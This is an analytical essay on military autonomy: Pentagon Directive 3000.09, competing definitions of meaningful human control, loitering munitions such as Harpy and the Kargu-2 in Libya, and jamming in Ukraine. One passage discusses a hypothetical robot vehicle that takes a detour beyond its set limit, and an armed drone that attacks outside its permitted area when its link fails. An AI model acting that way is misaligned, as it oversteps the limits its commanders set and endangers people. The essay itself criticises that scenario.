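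The American government replies that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances and even between functions of the same weapon. American diplomats had made a similar argument in 2016. On this view, human judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and taking appropriate care to obey the law of war, rather than controlling the weapon manually.

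The four weapons on the flow chart partly support this reply, because no single requirement suits them all. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make Phalanx useless, but it would barely hinder a drone that has a working radio link and spends half an hour looking for tanks.

But the Pentagon could define the standard and still vary it by category. It could set limits for each category, such as how old an operator's information about a target may be or how large an area a drone may search after launch. It could also publish what its officials treated as appropriate in past cases. Without either, three officials decide what the standard means, and outsiders cannot see their review.

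It is also unclear how often the review has taken place. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The publication inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review. The first explanation is quite plausible, since the exemptions covered most of what the American military was buying and the review does not apply to early research. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department was still largely unwilling to share information. The public record doesn't show whether a review that has blocked nothing has deterred bad proposals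 or has never been tested.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the risks and asked for narrower waivers and more transparent reviews. The history of SWORDS gives some support to its concern about waivers. By the Army's own account, the robot's engineering suffered because the request for it was urgent, and urgent programmes are the most likely to have skipped a step. But a war could produce a threat too urgent for two rounds of review, and the deputy secretary still has to take responsibility for the waiver. Making each waiver expire after a few months would address much of the objection while keeping the option. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

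Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint", because it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons within existing legal and ethical rules. Experts the publication interviewed agreed that the clearer procedure made approval easier. Horowitz would probably not dispute Wareham's description, since he has said that the directive prohibits no weapon. He and Wareham disagree about whether the United States should prohibit any autonomous weapons.

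### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The directive's requirement for human judgment seems to remain policy, though it may have lost some force inside the department. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argued that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently removed" the requirement. The Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy later that month. Its account seems safer, because a memo that sets priorities for buying AI does not obviously repeal a directive.

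The president's memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to a human on the loop than in it. The memorandum also emphasizes faster adoption and the chain of command. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from firing on their own side.

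## Meaningful human control: origin, definitions and objections

The Pentagon's standard lets its own officials decide how much human judgment a weapon needs. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a standard that an army could fail to meet. In 2013 they began to call it meaningful human control, by which they meant that a person must have real, informed control over each attack. The phrase spread quickly, but the people who use it still disagree about what it requires.

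### From a ban to a duty

On 19 November 2012, two days before the first version of Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Their definition of fully autonomous included weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. Applying the ban would therefore require a test of how much supervision is enough.

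Article 36 is a British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued for a positive duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control, with a ban on fully autonomous weapons as one part of it. The paper came out on 23 April 2013, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

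The paper criticised British policy. Four weeks earlier, a defence minister had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and legal if the system could be shown to apply the law of war properly. The two statements are compatible if programming a drone counts as controlling it. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out that reading. It pointed out that people set some of the parameters of any weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough.

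Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) that a supervisor's power to override a robot may be of little use, because the robot's decisions can take nanoseconds and the supervisor may not have access to the information behind them. He asked states for national moratoria, which stop short of a permanent ban. In the debate on the report, he told the Human Rights Council that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*.

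The wording "in one way or another" left much unspecified. In 2014 Heyns still hoped to set out "some of the elements" of meaningful human control in his next report, according to ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined the weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so a ban using that definition can be no clearer than the term.

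### Four definitions and one drone

Article 36 listed three minimum requirements in 2013:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term.
- **Action.** A person has to start the attack by a positive action.
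- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The control has to cover individual attacks. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration" of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The list does not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added requirements for timely intervention and for predictable and reliable technology.

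Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered a looser definition with three components in a 2015 primer for CNAS. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively. The definition does not require a decision about each target, and under the third component some of the control is exercised through design, testing and training before the weapon is used. The definition resembles Directive 3000.09 because Scharre had led the group that drafted the directive.

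Two Dutch-based philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, started from moral responsibility instead. As Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains, they borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from the literature on free will. People have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, would change course for ethical reasons, and reach the decision by their own thinking. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

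- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace any outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a button, a screen or a radio link. A crude missile that keeps flying when a bus pulls alongside its target fails the tracking condition, even though a person chose the target. A missile with software that recognised the bus and turned away, as the person who fired it would have wanted, would meet the condition better. So on this account more autonomy can mean more human control, a conclusion few campaigners would accept.

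In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits that a commander could check. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target (for example, only objects that are military by nature); on the duration, area and scale of use; on the situation (for example, only places without civilians); and on how people work with the weapon, so that they can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. It gave no figures for duration or area.

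Suppose a commander sends a drone with four missiles to attack any tank inside a five-kilometre square during the next half-hour. The software recognises tanks reliably, intelligence indicates that there are no civilians in the square, and jamming has cut the radio link. None of these authors discusses this case, so the verdicts below are inferences.

| Definition | Is the drone under meaningful human control? | What decides it |
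|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably not | Nobody considers each tank and its surroundings, unless the whole flight counts as one attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably | The commander made an informed decision about a tested weapon in a known area |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | It depends on the software | The drone must respond to reasons not to fire, such as a crew surrendering |
| ICRC | No | Target, time and area are limited, but nobody can supervise the drone or switch it off |

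Two governments could both endorse "meaningful human control" and still disagree about whether this drone flight is allowed. Some governments have moved to other wording. Britain's 2022 policy says that weapons which attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, but that wording doesn't settle the drone case either.

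### The argument, premise by premise

Behind most of these definitions is one argument, which can be set out like this:

1. Law and morality require a person to judge each attack.
2. Judging an attack takes information and time.
3. Some weapons deny people the information or the time.
4. Therefore states must ban those weapons or limit their use.

The first premise is weaker as a claim about existing law than as a moral claim. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, but Article 36 conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. This gap was one of its reasons for wanting a treaty.

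Its moral case rests on proportionality. No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgment. Article 36 added that the rules have force because people who could break them choose to comply, and a machine has no such choice. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building that may have families inside. The American soldiers can destroy the building with artillery, go in close and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. The legal principles of distinction and proportionality give them little help in choosing. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar point about identification, noting that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured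 or planting a bomb.

Heyns took the arguments for autonomous weapons seriously. Robots don't kill out of revenge or panic, and they don't rape. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, whereas a robot can move closer and wait until it comes under fire. If a machine did comply with the law better than soldiers do, armies might even have a duty to use it, and insisting on human judgment would then lead to more civilian deaths. But someone would first have to show that the machine complies better in the kind of place where the army means to use it. Still, the argument means that the case for human judgment is stronger in some places than in others. It is hard to resist for attacks on people in a town, but much weaker for a missile flying low over open water, where there is little left to judge. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

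The second premise seems sound. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that giving a decision to someone who lacks the time or information to make it turns that person into a scapegoat for bad design. But the premise doesn't specify when the judgment has to happen. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control allows more thought but relies on older information, while real-time control can draw on the latest information but sometimes leaves no time to use it.

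Information and time are also not enough by themselves to ensure meaningful human control. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide whether to fire, and his ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude. Under a definition that requires only that information be available, that engagement would qualify as meaningful human control.

Whether the third premise holds depends more on how a weapon is used than on the weapon itself. A Phalanx crew has almost no time to act, but it knows what stretch of sea it is in and can decide in advance whether to switch on the automatic mode. A commander who sends a drone into a set area has plenty of time before launch but can't know which tank it will find. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum with no clear boundary. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it detects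 a particular ship's sound leaves more undecided, and an uncrewed boat with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more, because its software has to interpret the order. People would lack the necessary information in every use only if nobody could predict the weapon's behaviour.

If the third premise is about uses, the argument supports limits on use better than bans. Banning Phalanx's automatic mode would take away a crew's last defence against missiles. Those who want weapons banned outright need another premise, for example that armies will abandon the limits once a war goes badly. Heyns gave that premise some support by recalling that armed forces at first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and ruled out attacks. The worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about governments and needs its own evidence.

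### Would artillery pass?

Horowitz and Scharre warned against defining control so strictly that weapons armies have long regarded as acceptable would fail, since such a definition would do little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons. For example, gunners fire shells at places they can't see, and neither shells nor many homing missiles can be recalled once fired.

In a 2021 chapter, Devitt treats meaningful control as dependent on competence and knowledge at the moment of release. An expert archer who feels the wind change and shoots during a lull has meaningful control, even though she can't change the arrow's course afterward. A novice who shoots rashly does not, however much he wants to hit the target. Devitt also discusses Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly on to a target that a person selected. If a child walks into the building after launch, Devitt notes, people have usually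 regarded the death as terrible but not as a moral failing of the crew, who did their best with what they knew.

That leaves out how long the weapon is in the air. Suppose civilian vehicles reach a target at random, one every ten minutes on average, and the crew last looked at the moment of launch. The chance that at least one vehicle has arrived since then is:

1 − e^(−minutes in flight ÷ 10)

| Attack | Time since the last look | Chance that a vehicle has arrived |
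|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 40 seconds | 6% |
| Short drone flight | 5 minutes | 39% |
| Long cruise missile flight | 1 hour | 99.8% |

A rule based only on the age of the information would restrict the cruise missile more than the drone, even if the drone picked its own target. Campaigners do not want that result, and can reasonably reply that the missile crew knows which building it is attacking and may have watched it for weeks to learn when people come and go. The commander of a searching drone can't study the surroundings of a tank that nobody has found yet. So a workable standard has to consider both how old the information is and how precisely it identifies the target. The ICRC's position avoids most of the artillery problem because it does not treat a weapon as autonomous if a person chose the particular target.

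In 2013, Article 36 acknowledged that ships' anti-missile guns and some artillery munitions with sensors already attack whatever matches certain indicators. Defenders of these weapons usually argue that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on the indicators or on the limits of place and time.

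Campaigners could also reply that long use doesn't make a weapon acceptable. Hardly anyone would take the city bombing of the Second World War as a model of human control. But campaigners who argue this should admit that the standard would restrict some weapons already in service, which makes the standard harder for armies to accept.

### Control without judgment

The United States objects to campaigners' choice of the word "control" because an operator who approves strikes by reflex has control but exercises little judgment. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, American diplomats added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". For instance, a doctrine statement in the Aegis naval combat system contains its crew's judgment about what is dangerous. Firlej and Taeihagh report that the United States also worries that "control" suggests a tool that depends on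 constant human input.

The point about reflexes is correct, but campaigners already accept it. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer signals them to. The two sides disagree instead about whether judgment that commanders, programmers and testers exercise in advance can replace judgment about the attack itself. American policy does not rely entirely on advance judgment, since the directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for input when it can't do what its operator intended. Firlej and Taeihagh see this rule as a classic case of direct control.

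The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 is a problem for both "control" and "judgment". The Patriot crew controlled the launch, because no missile would have launched if they had held back. The system's designers had also used plenty of judgment in writing its broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. But the crew had only one source of information, and replacing "control" with "judgment" would not have given them another.

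"Control" has a practical advantage over "judgment" because it is easier to verify. An investigator can check whether a weapon had an abort switch, whether the link worked and how many seconds passed before somebody pressed the button, but it is much harder to establish whether that person exercised judgment.

### Moving the decision to the planners

Some defence researchers would replace the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from three situations in which a person can't supervise properly: many machines act at once, a machine acts too fast, or it acts too slowly. As an example of the last, an uncrewed submarine may cross deep ocean at a few knots with nothing happening, and nobody watching it stays alert.

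Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for a machine, much as patients write an advance care directive setting out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The people who will be responsible would first work with the system in training, trials and simulations. The simulations would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people can follow each decision. Then, without time pressure and with expert advice, they would record what the system may do in which circumstances, and who will answer for it. Devitt does not specify what such a directive would have to prohibit.

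This seems a sensible way to prepare, and it would have helped the Patriot crews. But the analogy has two weak points. A patient who writes a directive accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them on behalf of strangers who were never asked. The military version would also leave interpretation to software instead of to doctors at the bedside, who can see what the patient failed to foresee.

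Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base the idea on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them work out how. They argue that direct control depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed armies want from autonomous machines. They also call it micromanagement, which is odd because they define meaningful human control in a way that does not require remote control.

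Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The robot's message doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after eventually hearing of it. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the robot used its initiative to serve the commander's intent.

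For an ambulance, it probably is one. But the robot could instead be an armed drone, with the edge of its permitted search area in place of the 5% limit. The drone detects a tank just outside that area, fails to reach the commander, and attacks because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. Directive 3000.09 requires the opposite. The drone exceeds its limit when the link is down, which is when limits on a weapon matter most.

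The proposal also has a gap because mission command between people depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not carry over to machines. They want to hold the military unit accountable as a team. But a robot can't face a court martial for overstepping an order, as an officer can, and spreading responsibility across a unit makes it easier for everyone in it to blame someone else.

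Still, the advocates of command describe war more accurately than the strictest definitions of control do, because commanders have never approved every shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war, and people make moral decisions throughout. They can make many of those decisions during planning if the plan is recent, covers a small area and stops the weapon when its assumptions fail. These conditions are close to the limits the ICRC recommends, so "command" needs most of the restrictions that "control" was supposed to provide.

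### What decades of air defence have made normal

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that armed forces have been deciding in practice what counts as human control while diplomats debated it. They studied 28 air defence systems, along with disasters including the loss of Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. As missiles got faster, armed forces automated one task after another, and each step made sense at the time. Operators who had once carried out engagements themselves now supervised machines that did it for them. Over decades of designing, buying and training with these systems, armed forces came to accept that a person who watches a screen and holds a veto is in control, although no government had negotiated or announced that standard.

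According to Bode and Watts, human control is meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, understands the situation well enough, and can question the machine's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three.

Bode and Watts see a danger that governments will point to air defences as proof that meaningful human control already exists. A treaty using the phrase would then require little more than the supervision a Phalanx gets, and armies could apply the same standard to drones over a town. Article 36 warned in 2013 of a "slippery slope" from such automated defences.

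Their evidence is limited because disasters show how supervision fails but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would also require counting successful interceptions, like the Gravely's in 2024. The Vincennes is an imperfect example because its crew erred mainly by trusting one another over the machine. It is also unclear how high the standard was before automation. Anti-aircraft gunners in the 1940s had seconds to identify a plane by its silhouette, and they shot down many friendly planes.

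The Pentagon's 2023 exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed boats and vehicles, issued two years after Bode and Watts published, weakens one argument that defenders of air defence systems could make. They could say that armies accept thin supervision only where a weapon protects people from attacks that leave no time for anything better. If armed forces kept to that case, air defence would not set a precedent, but the exemption goes beyond it.

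## Loitering munitions from Harpy to Libya, 1990–2021

Harpy, an Israeli weapon that a few armed forces have owned since the 1990s, flies over enemy territory for hours and picks its own targets, whereas a Phalanx gun stays on its ship and fires only at things that come towards it. Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that waits over an area for a target and then dives into it. Most later loitering munitions carry a camera and a radio link so that a person can choose the target, but it is much harder to establish whether a person did so in a particular attack.

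### How Harpy picks a radar

Harpy homes in on the signals that air-defence radars must transmit to find aircraft. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) dates its development to the 1980s and 1990s and lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey among its buyers.

Before launch, the crew programs a route, an area to search and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and circles. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Its receiver picks up radio signals, and its computer compares them with a stored library of enemy radars. If a signal matches, Harpy turns towards the source, dives and explodes.

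The Harpy's crew decides to destroy any enemy radar within a certain area and time, and the software selects the specific target without anyone's approval. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), promotes this autonomy in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025), which calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". IAI adds on its website that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is.

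If the enemy crew switches its radar off, Harpy loses the signal and can break off its attack, then circle again until that radar or another one starts transmitting. The people who launched a Harpy without a data link can't call off its attack themselves once it is in the air. The enemy crew must either switch the radar on and risk a hit or leave it off and let aircraft fly past unseen.

IAI developed a data link for Harpy in the early 2000s, so some versions may give operators more control. Harpy's design is well documented, but in 2021 the ICRC considered it unclear whether any armed force had ever used it in its autonomous mode.

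### Harop and Switchblade

IAI began work on Harop in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. FlightGlobal described it as a bigger, improved Harpy with a camera and a satellite link, which let the operator select targets while it loiters. Bode and Watts identify four points at which a person can control it:

1. The crew chooses the launch site and the area where Harop will wait.
2. The operator can redirect it during the flight.
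3. The operator looks at the target on video and decides whether to attack.
4. The operator can abort the dive if something changes on the ground.

A crew that launches Harpy without a data link has only the first of these. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes "remote human-in-the-loop mission control", and a Harop can try again after an aborted attack.

Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, applies the same idea on a much smaller scale. One soldier can carry the smaller model, the Switchblade 300, in its launch tube, and American special forces reportedly used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. According to an AeroVironment executive, the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer steers Switchblade there. Once the operator marks a target, Switchblade follows it even if it moves, but the operator can still call off the attack.

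The ability to abort helps only if the operator notices a problem in time. The Israeli company Elbit Systems says operators of its SkyStriker munition can abort until two seconds before impact. An operator who sees a child on the road three seconds before impact therefore has one second to react.

### One aircraft in several categories

In February 2019 IAI announced the Mini Harpy, which weighs 50 kg and carries a 7 kg warhead up to 100 km. It combines Harpy's radar homing with Harop's operator guidance, according to Lappin in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises both automatic search and engagement of targets "of all types" and a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. These claims are compatible because, according to the company's website, IAI offers a man in the loop or "Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

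The same aircraft could therefore fly three quite different missions:

| Order | Data link | Who picks the target | Pentagon category for this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack any listed type of radar in the area | None | The munition | Autonomous |
| Attack any listed type of radar in the area | Working, with an operator ready to abort | The munition | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Attack only the vehicle that the operator marks on video | Working | The operator | Semi-autonomous |

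If jamming cuts the link while Mini Harpy is hunting radars under supervision, nobody can stop it from attacking, unless the crew programmed it not to attack after losing the link. The enemy can thus change how much control humans have during a flight.

If the Pentagon wanted to buy a Mini Harpy that could autonomously attack any radar of a listed type, the weapon would need senior review, even if commanders planned to use only the camera. It would need review because an order to attack any such radar does not select a "specific target group".

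### A radar beside a hospital

Harpy drew little protest for years, although it fits most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The usual explanation is that it attacks radars, not people.

There is something to this. An air defence radar is military by nature, so it meets one of the limits that the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Software can recognise a known radar signal far more easily than it can tell a fighter from a farmer. But radars have crews, and a Harpy that hits one may well kill them. (They are usually lawful targets.)

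Other reasons probably mattered too. Air forces had been firing radar-homing missiles since the 1960s, so Harpy could look like a slower version of a familiar weapon, able to wait for a target. There was also no organised campaign against autonomous weapons until 2012. When the United States pressed Israel in 2004 and 2005 not to upgrade the Harpys it had sold to China, it was objecting to arming China rather than to the weapon's autonomy.

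Suppose a mobile radar parks beside a hospital and starts transmitting. The signal still matches the library, and Harpy has no camera to show the hospital. The radar is still a military objective, but destroying it there may do disproportionate harm to civilians. A Harop operator might see the hospital and wait for the radar to move, but Harpy's commander would have had to foresee the problem before launch, possibly hours earlier.

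How likely the problem is depends on the search area. Suppose the explosion endangers people within 150 metres, a circle of about 0.07 square kilometres, and that the radar stands at a random spot. The chance that at least one hospital, school or block of flats lies inside the circle is:

1 − e^(−buildings per km² × 0.07)

| Search area | Such buildings | Chance that one is within 150 m |
|---|---|---|
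| Thinly populated, 20 km by 20 km | 8 | 0.14% |
| Town, 5 km by 5 km | 40 | 11% |

These numbers are invented, and real crews don't park at random. They may hide in a town or illegally use a hospital as a shield, but the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to the patients. The case for Harpy is strong over an empty desert but weak over a town. Because it attacks radars, there is good reason to expect it to hit the right kind of object, but that doesn't protect people nearby.

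### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in April 2016, during four days of fighting over the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia's defence ministry said that one of them hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven. The Harop was developed from the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, but a bus emits none. If the ministry was right about the weapon, there was probably a human in the loop who chose the bus on video.

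Azerbaijan had many more loitering munitions by the war of September to November 2020. Bode and Watts cite estimates of 50 Harops, 100 SkyStrikers and 80 Orbiter 1Ks, a smaller Israeli type whose brochure lists "human targets". Azerbaijani forces seem to have attacked Armenian radars and missile launchers first. Later they also attacked artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers gathering behind the front.

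Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them towards the Armenian air defences, reportedly to lure the radars into transmitting. When the crews tracked and fired at the biplanes, the radars gave away their positions, and Harops dived on them. An October 2020 video appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an S-300, a long-range missile system.

It is unclear who or what selected those radars. An analyst quoted by Bode and Watts describes Harop picking up the radar signal and flying into its source, which resembles how Harpy works. IAI, however, describes an operator choosing the target on video. Bode and Watts suggest that Harop may be technically able to attack without human assessment, though crews currently operate it with a human in the loop.

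Azerbaijan published strike videos daily and showed them on big screens in its capital, Baku. The videos don't show whether a person approved each attack, and many don't show which type of munition was used. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and nobody has established how many were killed by loitering munitions.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya wrote in one paragraph of a 548-page report to the United Nations (2021) that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating fighters. The panel attributed the attacks to larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous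 weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and mentioned other loitering munitions without naming them.

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish defence company STM, is a 7 kg quadcopter with an explosive charge. It can fly for half an hour and has a range of 10 km. The panel said that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

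Many news outlets treated this as a historic first, though The Independent qualified the claim in its headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then added "Or so it would seem." The UN itself declined to comment, according to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database.

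The panel's text is decent evidence that Kargu-2s reached the government side, since the panel listed them among Turkey's violations of the embargo. It is much weaker evidence of an autonomous attack, because the word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted drone hit the convoys, and the passage gives no date, place or target for any particular Kargu-2 strike.

An attack without a data link does not have to be autonomous. An operator could enter the coordinates of a parked truck before launch, a function that STM advertised in a 2018 video. The operator could also mark a vehicle on the screen and let the software finish the flight, as operators later did in Ukraine. The drone would have chosen its own target only if it searched for anything resembling a truck or a person and then attacked. The word "find" suggests that it did, but the panel described how the weapons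 were programmed and did not reconstruct an attack.

The claim that a Kargu-2 killed somebody is even weaker. The next paragraph of the report mentions "significant casualties", but in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. People probably died in the drone attacks on the convoys, but the panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2.

The panel had limited material for its account of how foreign weapons changed the fighting. It listed confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media commentary. Turkey either did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or gave few details.

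STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. He said its AI was for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the UN report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* cites his insistence that the Turkish military has a clear procedure for giving the final order. A procedure for Turkish forces doesn't settle what the Kargu-2 could do or what happened in Libya.

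Before the UN report, STM advertised the Kargu-2 with "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning algorithms. Afterwards it said that the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation and that the operator fully performed the strike. Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed only the wording, not the technology. This seems right, since the new description appeared just after the bad publicity. The change suggests that the drone had some autonomous attack function, but not that anyone used it in Libya.

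Even if someone did use a Kargu-2 to attack autonomously, it may not have been the first such attack. The panel also listed a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the weapons supplied to the government side, without naming the supplier. The headlines were about the Kargu-2, but the Harpy would be a clearer case of an autonomous weapon if a crew launched it the way IAI advertises.

### A survey of 24 loitering munitions

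Bode and Watts surveyed 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, give the technical details and development history of each. The main report sorts them by their principal target: three types were for attacking radars, nine for armoured vehicles, and twelve for soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. (The table's headings say eight and 13, but its entries add up to nine and twelve.)

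| Feature | Number of systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated or autonomous navigation | All 24 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Some form of target or object recognition software, according to makers or other published descriptions | At least 8 |

Manufacturers presented most of the 24 as having a human in the loop who approves each target, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort. But Bode and Watts concluded that the munitions they examined appeared to have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets without further human intervention. Newer types were smaller, they found, and makers increasingly designed them for use against people and in cities, where the usual defence of Harpy is weakest.

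The evidence for some of the 24 systems does not fully support the finding about latent capability. Software that draws a box around a truck on a screen can help a person choose a target, but a munition needs more than that to attack by itself. Bode and Watts chose systems from leading producers, newer producers and recent wars, so eight out of 24 is not an estimate for all loitering munitions. They argue for a treaty in the report, which was published in collaboration with Article 36, but they openly acknowledge these uncertainties.

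Most of the evidence about autonomy comes from companies that sell the weapons, which have a reason to exaggerate it to customers and play it down to diplomats. STM seems to have at least played it down. Horowitz pointed out that makers often use the word "autonomy" for flight corrections that help a munition hit a target a person has already picked.

Even an accurate brochure can't show which mode a unit used, what its orders were, or how carefully an operator looked at the video before approving a strike. Bode and Watts therefore asked governments to publish more about how operators are trained and how they control these weapons.

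## Jamming and self-guiding drones in Ukraine, 2022–2026

Arms companies sell loitering munitions like Harop in small numbers at high prices. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have achieved much the same effect with enormous numbers of cheap drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera and steers it into a target, so a human is in the loop until impact. Jamming often breaks the connection in the last few seconds. Both sides have responded by letting software steer the end of the flight, and sometimes choose the target as well.

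### How a jammer cuts the link

The pilot sends commands to the drone by radio, and the drone sends video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can't pick out the real signal. The jammer doesn't have to be very powerful, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance and it is usually much closer to the drone than the pilot is. If the pilot is 5 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 m away, the noise reaches the drone 20², or 400, times as strong as the commands.

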